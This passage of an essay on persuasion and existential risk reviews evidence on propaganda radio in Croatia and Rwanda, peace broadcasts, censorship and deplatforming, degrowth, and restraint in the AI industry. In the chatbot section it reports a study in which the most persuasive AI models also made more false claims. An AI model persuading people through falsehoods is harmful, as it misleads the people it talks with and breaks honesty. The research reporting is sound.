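The persuasion rate is very uncertain because only 16 of the villages could receive the stations and the listening figures came from a street survey of 70 people. The result for votes was similar in 2011, but there was little sign of an effect in 2003, when many refugees had not yet returned and engineers were still repairing transmitters. Better radio reception in general does not seem to explain the result, because Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, made no difference.

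A laboratory experiment also supports it. Croatian students who heard a few minutes of Serbian public radio became more hostile to Serbs than students who heard Croatian radio, but no more hostile to Bosnians or Hungarians. A less nationalistic Serbian station had a smaller effect. None of the news items mentioned the war, although one song on the public station's recording honoured a Serbian commander accused of war crimes. National pride in one country can therefore strengthen extremists in its rival, even if nobody intends it.

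### The Rwandan hate station

During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, the radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority, and sometimes told listeners where to find particular victims. Hills blocked its signal in many places. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compared reception with the number of people later prosecuted for violence in each village. When coverage was one standard deviation higher, participation was 12 to 13 percent higher. By this estimate, the broadcasts accounted for about 51,000 perpetrators, or a tenth of the total. A rival station that did not call for genocide had no such effect.

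Most of the effect on organised militias was indirect. About 6,000 people joined in militia violence because their own village received RTLM, and another 16,000 because neighbouring villages did. This fits evidence from interviews with perpetrators that the broadcasts influenced a few local leaders, who then recruited others in person. It also resembles Granovetter's riot, in which a few people with low thresholds can bring in many others. RTLM may have lowered people's thresholds by making clear that nobody would be punished for killing Tutsis.

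Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that people who could receive a station did not necessarily listen to it. DellaVigna and colleagues asked some villagers what they listened to, but Yanagizawa-Drott had no comparable survey. Danning adds that other researchers have struggled to find a significant link between the broadcasts and participation. He also found that reception data did not help to predict violence in villages that had not been used to fit the model. This weakens the estimate, but does not show that the station had no effect. Violence varied between villages for many reasons, so even if the station caused a tenth of it, knowing where it could be received might improve predictions very little.

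The political scientist Scott Straus, who interviewed perpetrators, thinks the broadcasts mattered only because of the violence around them. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) points out that an estimate like Yanagizawa-Drott's cannot disprove this. Every village he compared was in a country where the government was already organising mass murder, so his estimate does not measure what the same broadcasts would have done in peacetime.

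### Radio that calms

The best-known test of a calming broadcast also took place in Rwanda. In the 2000s, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck arranged for people in about a dozen communities to hear a radio drama every month for a year. She randomly assigned some communities to hear a story about two feuding villages, written to discourage prejudice and violence, and the others to hear a drama about health.

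The story about the villages did little to change listeners' personal beliefs, even about the causes of violence, which it was designed to explain. But it changed their ideas about how people should behave. They became more accepting of marriage between groups, for example, and more willing to disagree openly. At the end of the study, Paluck gave each group a stereo and tapes to share. Groups that had heard the health drama tended to leave these with a local official, whereas groups that had heard the village story argued for longer and more often decided to manage them together.

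This is a change in norms more than in private conviction, as it was among the men in Riyadh who learned what their neighbours thought. It may be enough to make violence less likely, since many people join in because others have. But the experiment covered few communities, the groups listened together, and Paluck measured the results soon after the year ended. The experiment doesn't show whether the new norms would survive a political crisis.

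Her later experiment in the Democratic Republic of Congo had a worse result. A drama about conflict between communities was broadcast in every area, but in some areas a talk show followed it and encouraged listeners to discuss it. Listeners in those areas talked more, as intended, but they also became less tolerant, dwelt more on their grievances and were less willing to help people they disliked. If listeners are already angry, discussion may remind them of the reasons.

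A government can keep up a message for much longer than a researcher can. After the Rwandan genocide, the government used national radio to promote the idea that people were Rwandans first, not Hutus or Tutsis. Arthur Blouin and Sharun Mukand compared places where hills blocked the radio signal with places where they didn't. People with better reception thought less in ethnic terms, trusted members of the other group more and were more willing to meet them in person.

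Rwandans have good reason to guard what they say, because the government punishes talk it considers ethnically divisive. Blouin and Mukand therefore also used a memory test. People who think in ethnic terms tend to unintentionally mix up speakers from the same ethnic group, so the result is harder to fake than a survey answer. Still, the broadcasts worked alongside censorship and one-party dominance, and might have been less effective if listeners had been free to hear the opposite view.

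### Can people learn to be less selfish?

There is good evidence that adults can make children less selfish. Fabian Kosse and colleagues studied about 700 families in Bonn and Cologne, Germany. They randomly selected some primary-school-age children from disadvantaged families and offered each a mentor, usually a university student, who spent an afternoon with the child most weeks for a year. The pairs cooked, played or went on outings, and the mentors did not give lessons in generosity.

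The children with mentors became more willing to share and more trusting, and their mothers described them as more helpful. Two years after the programme ended, they were still ahead of the control group, and the gap between them and children from better-off families had narrowed. But sharing with another child is very different from paying for pandemic defence, and nobody yet knows whether the difference lasts into adulthood. Giving every child a mentor would also require a very large number of volunteers.

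It is less clear that education can make adults more selfish. In 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported that American economics students betrayed their partners in 60 percent of prisoner's dilemma games, compared with 39 percent for other students. In this game, each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if neither betrays than if both do. Frank and colleagues suspected that students became more selfish by studying economists' models, which often assume that people are selfish. They also found that students in one economics course became more likely over the term to expect dishonesty from themselves and others.

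But selfish people may be more likely to choose economics. Daniele Girardi and colleagues tested students before and after intermediate microeconomics courses, and compared the changes with those among students on another course. They found no discernible effect on selfishness or on how selfish students thought other people were, whatever the microeconomics course taught. This is better evidence than a comparison of economists with everyone else, but it covers only one term. Students at that level had also usually taken economics before, so an earlier course might already have changed them.

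Girardi and colleagues found some evidence that the courses made students less opposed to very restrictive immigration policies. Several other outcomes showed little change, so this result may be due to chance. If the effect is real, a course could change attitudes to foreigners without making students more selfish, which would be another reason to treat nationalism and egoism as different problems.

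### Is hostility easier to spread than to reduce?

Efforts to teach hostility provide more dramatic examples than efforts to teach tolerance, but they also involved much more work. The Nazis controlled schools, youth groups and broadcasting for 12 years. In a 2021 review of 418 experiments on reducing prejudice, Paluck and colleagues found that about three-quarters tested brief, inexpensive measures whose long-term effects were unknown. Even if a short video fails to make people tolerant, 12 years of teaching might still succeed. Researchers also have more reason to study propaganda that came before a catastrophe than propaganda that people ignored.

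Hostile messages have not clearly worked better than opposing ones carried by the same medium. German radio hindered the Nazis before 1933 and helped them afterwards. Rwandan radio appears to have spread ethnic violence in 1994 and later reduced ethnic division. In both countries, radio's effect depended largely on who controlled the transmitters. The audience also mattered, as Nazi broadcasts backfired where few people had been antisemitic beforehand.

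The pattern was similar in Germany, where Voigtländer and Voth found less than half as many committed antisemites among people born in the 1940s as among those born in the 1930s. Most of the younger group went to school after the Nazis had fallen. Antisemitism fell about as quickly from one generation to the next as it had risen. But it fell because later children learned something different, and many of those who had grown up under the Nazis kept their beliefs for another 50 or 60 years. Even among Germans born after 1975, antisemitism was more common in towns where the indoctrination had been most effective.

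Broadcasts that incite violence need to persuade fewer people than broadcasts that call for calm. A few thousand killers can start a massacre, so a call for calm may persuade 95 percent of its listeners and still fail. RTLM's first recruits also seem to have brought in many others, whereas people who stay at home do not recruit anyone as visibly.

Small changes in average opinion can matter in either direction. Suppose attitudes follow a bell curve and 3.6 percent of people are extremists. If teaching made everyone more tolerant by 0.2 standard deviations, that share would fall to about 2.3 percent, a cut of more than a third. The share would fall less if the teaching mainly influenced people who were already tolerant. This is a real risk, because Nazi teaching worked best on people already inclined to agree with it.

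### Conversations with chatbots

Unlike a textbook or radio station, a chatbot can adapt its arguments to each person. In a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with AI models changed opinions on political issues, and that somewhat over a third of the change remained a month later. The most persuasive models also made more false claims. Most of the issues concerned domestic policy, so the study provides little evidence about hostility between nations.

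Thomas Costello and colleagues came closer to measuring such hostility. They asked Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory to discuss it with a chatbot instructed to refute it. Participants became less convinced of the theory, and those who had disliked Jews came to view them somewhat more favourably. This suggests factual arguments can reduce some hostility, at least among people willing to listen. However, participants in both experiments were paid to have the conversation, whereas a committed nationalist at home could end it or choose a chatbot that agreed with him.

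### Tools for any government

All of these methods can also serve bad causes. The Chinese textbooks taught students facts about elections while making them more sceptical of unrestrained democracy. Even the effects of mentoring depend on the mentor, since the Hitler Youth also gave children regular attention from slightly older leaders, whom many of the children admired. Someone could also instruct a chatbot that can talk people out of conspiracy theories to promote them.

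To promote cosmopolitanism effectively as a way of reducing existential risk, a government would need influence over what every child learns and what most adults hear. The problem is that its successor would inherit that influence. The Weimar government brought German radio under state control before it fell, and Hitler inherited that control.

Dividing control among local schools, independent broadcasters and rival parties makes such a takeover harder, but it also makes it harder to spread a cosmopolitan message to everyone. For a country that is already fairly peaceful, the protection is probably worth the lost influence, because a few years of hostile teaching can affect a generation for life. Rwanda's leaders in 1994 had just lived through the opposite case, in which a hostile message was already on the air and leaving it unanswered also did harm.

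## Bans, censorship and backlash

A government or company can remove a hostile message instead of answering it. In May 1994, American officials considered jamming the Rwandan radio station RTLM from an aircraft, but decided against it because it would be expensive and might break international broadcasting law. Nobody knows how many lives jamming would have saved.

People who suppress an idea may want fewer people to see it, express it or believe it, and they can achieve one of these aims without the others. If a website deletes every nationalist post, its users will see less nationalism, but the people who wrote the posts may keep their views and publish them elsewhere. Trying to suppress a belief or identity may even cause a backlash that strengthens it. Most studies of bans measure what people see or write, because websites record both, and few measure what people believe.

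### When websites remove people

Some of the best evidence that removal works comes from Facebook. In *Disrupting hate*, Thomas and Wahedi (2023) studied six occasions when the company removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. Facebook acted whenever its investigators had enough evidence, so Thomas and Wahedi could compare audiences that had just lost their leaders with audiences that had not yet lost them. People in these audiences saw an average of 4.9 pieces of hateful content a day, and a removal cut that by nearly half a piece, or about a tenth. They also saw less hateful content from people Facebook had not removed, and posted slightly less of it themselves.

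By contrast, the leaders' closest followers at first saw and posted more hateful content than before, but within two months they were seeing and posting less. Thomas and Wahedi, who both worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, could not observe other websites. They argue that if the closest followers could easily have followed the organisation elsewhere, they would have become less active on Facebook immediately. Their argument is reasonable for the first few weeks, but the later decline might mean that some had found another site by then.

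Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, studied two forums that Reddit closed in 2015, one for mocking fat people and one for racism against black Americans. Compared with similar Reddit users, members who stayed on Reddit used 91 percent fewer hate words if they came from the first forum and 81 percent fewer if they came from the second. For a broader list of words selected by software, the reductions were 82 and 59 percent.

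Much of this fall may reflect the loss of the forums themselves, since the figures for the period before the ban appear to include posts there. Many members moved to other parts of Reddit, where they used hate words about as often as before. Removing a place to express contempt does not show that Reddit changed anyone's mind. About 21 percent of the fat-mocking forum's members stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10 percent of similar users. More than 1,500 of its members' usernames also appeared on Voat, a rival site where similar forums continued. Chandrasekharan and colleagues concluded that the ban had worked for Reddit but had probably not made the internet as a whole less hateful.

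After the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter banned Donald Trump and about 70,000 other accounts. Stefan McCabe and colleagues measured how often people posted links to misinformation before and after the bans. They followed about 600,000 American users, of whom Twitter banned 1,361, according to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*. *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reports that the share of posts with such links fell sharply. People who had followed the banned accounts also shared less misinformation, and many believers in the QAnon conspiracy theory left Twitter without being banned. But the riot also changed what people were reading and discussing, so McCabe and colleagues could not say how much of the fall the bans caused.

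Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, inferred people's political leanings from the news sites they linked to. Just after the bans, the Twitter users in their sample shared more extreme sources, a change about as large as moving from the Washington Post to HuffPost. Over the following year they drifted back towards the centre, while similar Reddit users did not. But conservatives were more likely than others to have stopped posting by 2022, and the study cannot show whether those people had become more moderate.

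### Following people to other sites

Studies of more than one website are less encouraging. Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters, was offline for about six weeks after the Capitol riot because technology companies stopped serving it. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) found that total activity on fringe sites increased during those weeks, as rivals such as Gab and Rumble grew. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) found that people whom Twitter had banned were more likely to keep using its rival Gettr than people who could still use both.

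Banned people seem to lose much of their wider audience, as *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) reports. A ban may therefore keep an idea away from the general public while its most committed supporters gather elsewhere.

Whether banning a movement makes the world safer depends on which of its followers are dangerous. Suppose a movement has 900 casual followers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out an attack, and 100 committed followers, each with a 1 in 100 chance. The expected number of attacks is 1.09, of which casual followers account for only 0.09. If a ban drives away every casual follower but makes the committed ones 10% more likely to attack, the expected number rises to 1.1. The ban might still help in the long run, because recruiting would be harder.

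### German in American schools

The clearest evidence of a lasting backlash comes from the United States after the First World War. In 1919, Indiana and Ohio banned German from elementary schools, including the private schools where many German-American children had been taught in German. *Backlash* (Fouka, 2016) used census and army records to compare the sons of German immigrants in the two states with those in neighbouring Michigan and Kentucky. It also compared boys young enough to be affected by the ban with older boys.

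German-American men who were of school age under the ban were 7 to 9 percentage points less likely to volunteer for the US Army in the Second World War, and 6 to 9 points more likely to marry another German-American. They also gave their children more distinctively German names, a change Fouka compares to calling a son Adelbert instead of Ted.

The ban and the general hostility to Germany reduced contact with the language. According to the University of Illinois, the share of American high school students learning German fell from 25 percent before the war to 0.6 percent in 1922. But Fouka suggests that parents who cared about German culture taught their children more of it at home once the schools had stopped. The effect on children's names was stronger in counties with more Lutherans, whose churches were especially attached to German schooling. It was also stronger where Germans were a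 smaller minority and parents could not rely on neighbours to pass on the culture. Among men with only one German parent, the effects on names and marriage were weaker or absent, though these men were also less likely to volunteer.

The size of the backlash is uncertain. Fouka compared only four states, and the marriage result appeared only after she allowed for the size of the German population. A stricter test could not distinguish it from chance. A summary by SIOE, a society of institutional economists, puts one of the effects she found at only about 1 percentage point. It also describes a study that found immigrant children were becoming American quickly anyway and laws requiring English in schools made little difference.

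Hostility may also have had the opposite effect in public. In *Are You an "American" or a "Hun"?*, Salamon writes that many German-Americans in Ohio changed their surnames and spoke less German in public, and concludes that wartime hysteria led them to assimilate further. Both accounts could be right if people hid their German identity from strangers while some parents passed on more of it at home.

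### Censorship that people hardly notice

Censorship can work without much force if most people don't miss what they cannot see. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing free tools for getting around China's internet controls. Of the students who received only the tools, fewer than 5 percent used them to read foreign news, according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*

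Other students also received four months of newsletters and news quizzes with small cash prizes. They went from almost never reading the New York Times's Chinese website to reading it for 5.6 minutes a week, and they continued after the prizes stopped. They became more pessimistic about China's economy, and their trust in the government was 21 percent lower. SCCEI suggests that students had ignored foreign news because they underestimated its value, not because they feared punishment or had no interest in politics. Their roommates learned only a little of the news from them. Chen and Yang therefore think that China's censorship could survive even if many people gained free access to the whole internet.

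The political scientist Margaret Roberts describes much of this censorship as friction, which makes forbidden material slightly inconvenient to reach. But people will put up with inconvenience if they suddenly lose something they use every day. On 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram. Nearly half of the people who had been posting from mainland China stopped, but the rest used software that gets around the controls. One such app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among the most downloaded iPhone apps in China.

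The same software also opened sites that the government had blocked for years. Daily Twitter sign-ups from mainland China rose by more than 600 percent, and banned Wikipedia pages on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square crackdown drew many more visitors. In APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, Roberts explains that the newcomers had mostly wanted entertainment but soon moved from pictures of pop stars to politics. The block backfired, but this was not strictly a backlash, because people did not need to be angry about censorship, or even interested in politics, to read what the government wanted to hide.

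### What makes a ban backfire

No study has tested why some bans succeed and others backfire. Any answer has to be inferred from a few cases that differ in many other ways, but three conditions seem to matter.

A ban is more likely to work if people can easily replace what they lose with something harmless. Casual followers of a banned hate group still had the rest of Facebook, but keen Instagram users had friends and habits there that they could not move to another site. An easy substitute defeats the ban if it carries the same idea, as Voat did for Reddit's former members and as lessons at home did for German-American children.

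Sudden bans seem useful against a few organisers, but risky when they disrupt the habits of a whole population. Facebook removed all of a group's known leaders at once so that nobody would be left to rebuild it. China's sudden block affected millions of ordinary users and gave them all a reason, on the same day, to learn how to evade censorship.

People are also more likely to resist a ban that attacks their identity. Indiana and Ohio banned the language of whole families, most of whom had done nothing wrong, while Facebook removed particular people for belonging to hate organisations. Even then, the people closest to the banned leaders reacted badly for a time.

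By these standards, nationalism would be very hard to suppress. Many people hold it as part of their identity, can pass it on through families, songs and sport, and may take a ban as proof that the nation has enemies. Closing the accounts of a violent nationalist group is much more likely to work than forbidding flags or patriotic holidays. Aird's expectation that restrictions will meet resistance applies better to bans on flags and holidays than to account closures.

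### Who decides what to suppress

Even a ban that works could raise existential risk, because it gives someone the power to decide which ideas other people may hear. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes that he cannot be wrong. The opinion may be true, or contain part of the truth. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to answer it forget the reasons for their own beliefs. Mill considered the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius the most enlightened man of his time, yet Marcus Aurelius persecuted Christians because he sincerely believed that their religion would pull society apart.

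One reply is that governments have to act on fallible judgements all the time, as when they raise taxes or go to war. Mill agreed, but he thought people were justified in relying on a judgement only if others were free to prove it wrong. He also denied that truth always survives persecution. Evidence that bans can work therefore strengthens his objection, since an effective censor can suppress true ideas as well as false ones.

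Censorship can suppress true warnings. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for telling colleagues about cases of a new illness, which turned out to be Covid-19. A government that could silence all its critics might never discover that it had suppressed a true warning. Censorship could also help make its rule permanent.

A power to censor can pass to the nationalists it was meant to restrain, as control of German radio did. Even without a change of government, officials may use it against the nationalists' opponents. During a war, a government has more reason to suppress pacifism than nationalism. In 1918, the American socialist Eugene Debs gave an antiwar speech in Ohio, and a federal court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

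The opposing view is that a democracy can destroy itself by tolerating its enemies. Karl Loewenstein, a political scientist who had left Nazi Germany, argued in 1937 for "militant democracy". Fascists had used free speech and elections to gain power and had then abolished both. He wanted democracies to defend themselves with measures such as bans on party militias and political uniforms, even if that meant temporarily restricting some rights.

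In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper agreed that unlimited tolerance would eventually destroy tolerance, but he thought it unwise to suppress intolerant ideas while argument and public opinion could keep them in check. He reserved force for movements that refused to argue and taught their followers to answer arguments with violence. Mill thought a newspaper should be free to claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish someone for saying so to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house. Any of these views would have permitted a government to silence RTLM while it was directing killers to their victims. The harder cases are movements that have not yet turned to violence.

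Both sides can find support in Weimar Germany. Several German states banned Hitler from speaking in public in the mid-1920s, and the Nazis used the bans in their propaganda. The national government banned his storm troopers in April 1932, but a new chancellor lifted that ban two months later. Loewenstein's supporters can reasonably say that these measures were too weak and too brief. But in February 1933, Hitler's government used emergency powers already in the Weimar constitution to suspend freedom of the press and arrest its opponents.

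West Germany's 1949 constitution let only the Constitutional Court ban a party, to keep that power from the government. The court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. In 2017 it refused to ban the far-right NPD, which it considered hostile to the constitution but too weak to threaten it. Requiring a court ruling makes it harder for a government to ban its rivals, but the court's test delays a ban until a party is strong, and by then the party may have millions of voters who would see a ban as an attack on themselves.

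## Can a society choose to value growth less?

A society could slow its economic growth without bans if its people cared less about getting richer. This would work only if growth depends partly on what people value, not just on their machines, skills and natural resources.

### How much growth owes to culture

In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), the economic historian Joel Mokyr traces the Industrial Revolution to a change in the beliefs of educated Europeans between about 1500 and 1700. Followers of Francis Bacon came to think that people could improve their lives by studying nature, and that ancient authorities could be wrong. They exchanged results by letter across Europe, and a thinker who offended one ruler could often move to another country. China had long been ahead in technology, but Mokyr thinks its civil service examinations led talented men to study classical texts instead.

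Mokyr's account is plausible, but we can't test whether the Industrial Revolution would have happened without Bacon. Robert Allen, another economic historian, attributes it to Britain's high wages and cheap coal, which made it profitable to replace workers with machines. Even if Mokyr is right, the beliefs that mattered were those of a small elite. Most of the public could lose interest in growth today without changing the minds of inventors and investors.

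Growth became a goal of government much later. Matthias Schmelzer's *The Hegemony of Growth* (2016) uses the archives of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, to show how officials came to treat rising output as the main aim of economic policy after the Second World War. In 1961 OECD members set a target of 50 percent growth over the decade, or about 4.1 percent a year. Governments have therefore not always pursued growth in this way, and could presumably stop. But the goal may not have produced the growth, because several members had already grown faster than that in the 1950s. Governments have also continued to want growth since then, yet *Post-growth* (Kallis, Hickel and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on how societies could do without growth, shows that growth in income per head has declined in rich countries since 1960.

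The economists Roland Bénabou, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni found that more religious countries, and more religious American states, produce fewer patents per person, after allowing for differences such as income and education. In international surveys, more religious people also tended to view new ideas, risk-taking and technology less favourably. But science may weaken religion as well as religion slowing science, and their theory allows for both. The United States is also unusually innovative despite being unusually religious for a rich country. The findings are therefore good evidence that attitudes and innovation are correlated, but weak evidence that a government could slow innovation by changing attitudes.

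### Europe's shorter hours

Working hours provide a better test, because Western Europeans did give up income for leisure. In *Work and Leisure in the U.S. and Europe* (2005), Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote reported that people of working age, including those without jobs, worked an average of 25.1 hours a week in the United States and 18.6 in Germany.

A long-standing European taste for leisure cannot explain why Europeans now work fewer hours than Americans, because they worked more than Americans as late as the 1960s. The economist Edward Prescott blamed higher European taxes, but Alesina and colleagues replied that most studies find taxes affect working hours too little to explain the gap. They attributed most of the gap to unions and regulation. As European industries declined, unions demanded shorter hours and longer holidays to spread the remaining work among more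 people.

People may have come to value leisure more because of rules that gave them more time off. A holiday is more enjoyable when friends and family are also off work, so once the law gives everyone a long summer break, people value it more and voters defend it. If this is right, the members of a society can come to want less income without first being persuaded that income is unimportant. However, comparisons between countries cannot fully separate the effects of rules from those of taste, since unions are unlikely to have fought for shorter hours that their members did not want.

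Germans work 26 percent fewer hours than Americans. If an hour's work produces the same amount in both countries, moving from American to German hours would reduce output by 26 percent, or about 15 years' growth at 2 percent a year. If the change took three decades, growth would slow by one percentage point a year over that period, then return to its old rate, leaving output lower than it would otherwise have been. Shorter hours would also do little to slow technological progress worldwide. While Germans took longer holidays, they and everyone else kept inventing and buying new machines.

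### What degrowth is for

The most developed programme for valuing growth less comes from ecological economics. Kallis and colleagues use "post-growth" for the view that societies should pursue human wellbeing within environmental limits instead of GDP growth. Degrowth, a more radical version, calls for a planned, democratic transformation of the economy to drastically reduce environmental damage and inequality. Its supporters expect this to lower GDP, but they do not seek a lower GDP for its own sake.

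Kallis and colleagues argue that it is hard to increase output without increasing environmental damage. Several rich countries cut their carbon emissions between 2005 and 2015 while their economies grew, but many of them were growing unusually slowly at the time. Kallis and colleagues find no evidence of a lasting fall in the use of materials such as metals and biomass while GDP rises. They also argue that above a certain income, extra growth does little for wellbeing.

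The main degrowth proposals include a basic income, guaranteed jobs, free or cheap basic services and shorter working hours. Degrowth is not intended to prevent extinction, and none of these proposals deals with engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or AI. It does resemble differential progress in one respect, because its supporters want to shrink damaging industries while expanding useful ones. But they choose the industries mainly by their effects on nature and society, and a laboratory that makes pathogens more infectious could easily pass that test because it uses little steel or fuel.

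Kallis and colleagues mention technological risk once, citing economic research in which the best rate of consumption growth falls close to zero when people value safety highly enough. But slow growth in consumption is different from slow growth in technology. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people hold back consumption to pay for safety while technology continues to advance.

Two economic models, LowGrow SFC, which uses Canadian data, and Eurogreen, which uses French data, suggest that a rich country could manage without much growth. In both, slower growth reduces emissions, and shorter working hours stop unemployment from rising as workers become more productive. Alesina and colleagues found that shorter hours in Europe did not seem to have increased employment, which gives some reason for doubt. The models also include policies that Europe did not adopt at the time, such as guaranteed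 jobs in Eurogreen.

In *Reviewing studies of degrowth*, Savin and van den Bergh examined 561 academic publications on degrowth and classified almost 90 percent as opinion rather than analysis. Only 17 used a mathematical model and 54 analysed data, often from small or unusual samples. One study described an American ecovillage of about 30 people, and two surveyed people attending degrowth conferences. Of the few studies that considered public support, most concluded that degrowth was politically infeasible.

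Parrique, in a reply to the review, objects to its method and quotes Kallis calling it "a bad-faith hit piece". Savin and van den Bergh included only publications with "degrowth" or "post-growth" in the title, which excluded Eurogreen, one of the two models that Kallis and colleagues rely on most. Their count therefore understates the serious research on the subject. They do discuss Eurogreen, and point out that its degrowth scenario reduces inequality but increases the public deficit. Their doubts about whether voters would accept degrowth do not depend on the count.

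Polls give little sign that Americans want less growth, even when they want less of a particular technology. An October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that most people in the same poll said growing the American economy should be a high priority for the government as it deals with AI.

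### One person producing less

Someone who wants slower growth can act without waiting for a majority. Aird, in his essay for Convergence Analysis, mentioned "being less economically productive yourself". If a woman who produces $100,000 worth of goods and services a year decides to produce half as much, she reduces world output, which is about $120 trillion a year, by one part in 2.4 billion. At 3 percent growth, the world adds that much output in less than half a second, so she keeps the world economy that far behind where it would have been for as long as she works less.

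A million people like her would reduce world output by $50 billion, or about 0.04 percent, setting it back five days. Even if technology were also delayed by five days, the effect on existential risk would be tiny. At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, the risk over five days is about one in 70,000. The delay could add or remove that much risk, because it is unsettled whether slower growth is safer.

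Employers would also hire replacements or buy machines, and customers would go to competitors. If this made up half of the lost output, the delay would shrink to two and a half days. People with rare skills are harder to replace, so a few hundred leading AI researchers resigning together would probably slow dangerous technology more than a million office workers going part-time, and would not make the world noticeably poorer.

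Earning less also leaves people with less to give away. If the million had earned the missing $50 billion and donated just 1 percent of it to reducing existential risk, they would have given $500 million a year. That is five times what Ord estimates the world was spending specifically on this in 2020. Almost anyone who is worried about extinction and willing to make a sacrifice would do better to work normally and donate some of the income.

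### Slowing everything to slow one thing

A whole country that chose slower growth would have a larger effect, but mostly on activities other than dangerous research. The world spends roughly 2 percent of its output on research and development, and dangerous research is a small part of that. If every activity shrank in proportion, about 98 percent of the reduction would come from areas such as housing, food and transport. Vaccine research would shrink by the same proportion as weapons research. Governments would also collect less tax to pay for disease monitoring and protective equipment.

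If only some countries chose to value growth less, the others would gain influence. Suppose countries with 40 percent of world output stopped growing while the rest grew at 3 percent a year. The rest would double their output in about 23 years, and their share of the total would rise from 60 to 75 percent. The countries that kept growing would then decide how carefully the world handled new technology, even though the countries most willing to give up growth for safety might well be the ones whose caution the world most needed.

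Stagnation might also make domestic politics nastier, as Friedman argues. Kallis and colleagues accept that it threatens the stability of institutions as long as these depend on growth, so they want countries to redesign their welfare systems first. A successful redesign might prevent this, but a country that slipped into stagnation without one would still face the danger.

Many people who want to slow AI reject the comparison with degrowth. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development and has proposed that the United States and China jointly pause the most advanced AI research. In Semafor's *View*, he says "we're not exactly de-growthers", and that people who want the benefits of growth have to avoid the risks. According to the article, existing AI could support years of economic growth even if nobody built a more powerful system.

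### Stigma against a single technology

Disapproval of one technology avoids much of this waste. A fairly successful example is the disapproval of heritable genome editing, in which scientists change an embryo's genes and the resulting person can pass the changes on. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within days, as did many scientists abroad. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

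Scientists stigmatised one use of gene editing without stopping progress in the rest of the field. In a survey published in 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and that none explicitly permitted it. Gene editing in patients, whose children do not inherit the changes, continued to advance. Britain and the United States approved the first such treatment, for sickle-cell disease, in 2023.

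Doctors had several reasons besides stigma not to edit embryos. Editing could cause unintended mutations, and most couples who carry an inherited disease can already have a healthy child by screening embryos. Doctors who waited gave up little money and no military advantage. The norm against editing may also be weakening as the possible rewards grow. In 2025, an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be done safely.

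Advanced AI is much harder to restrain through norms than human gene editing. More than a billion people use AI, companies expect enormous profits from better systems, and governments want them for their armed forces. Violations are also harder to detect. A baby with edited genes is clear evidence that somebody broke the norm, but an AI company can make a dangerous advance inside a data centre, and outsiders may not hear of it for months.

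Public unease about AI is broad but falls well short of stigma. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent of Americans surveyed in February 2026 thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2 percent too slowly. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few Americans want to stop AI development, and that most think the United States must develop AI faster than China. Someone who thinks both that AI is advancing too quickly and that the United States must outpace China may not blame any particular company for keeping up.

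Religious leaders have also tried to shape opinion. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. American polls show no clear effect, since the share of people who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in October as in February. But the pollsters asked the question differently, and Pew let people answer "not sure". An encyclical might also matter more by influencing what politicians and engineers feel able to say in public than by changing how many people are worried.

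### Restraint inside the industry

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not yet ask for a slowdown. The letter, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

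In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the AI industry had to slow down enough to get through a treacherous period safely. In November 2026, he announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no particular incident prompted the delay, and Amodei said he would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory. He called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

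Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence that investors will tolerate a delay, and they may have thought that this one would cost almost nothing.

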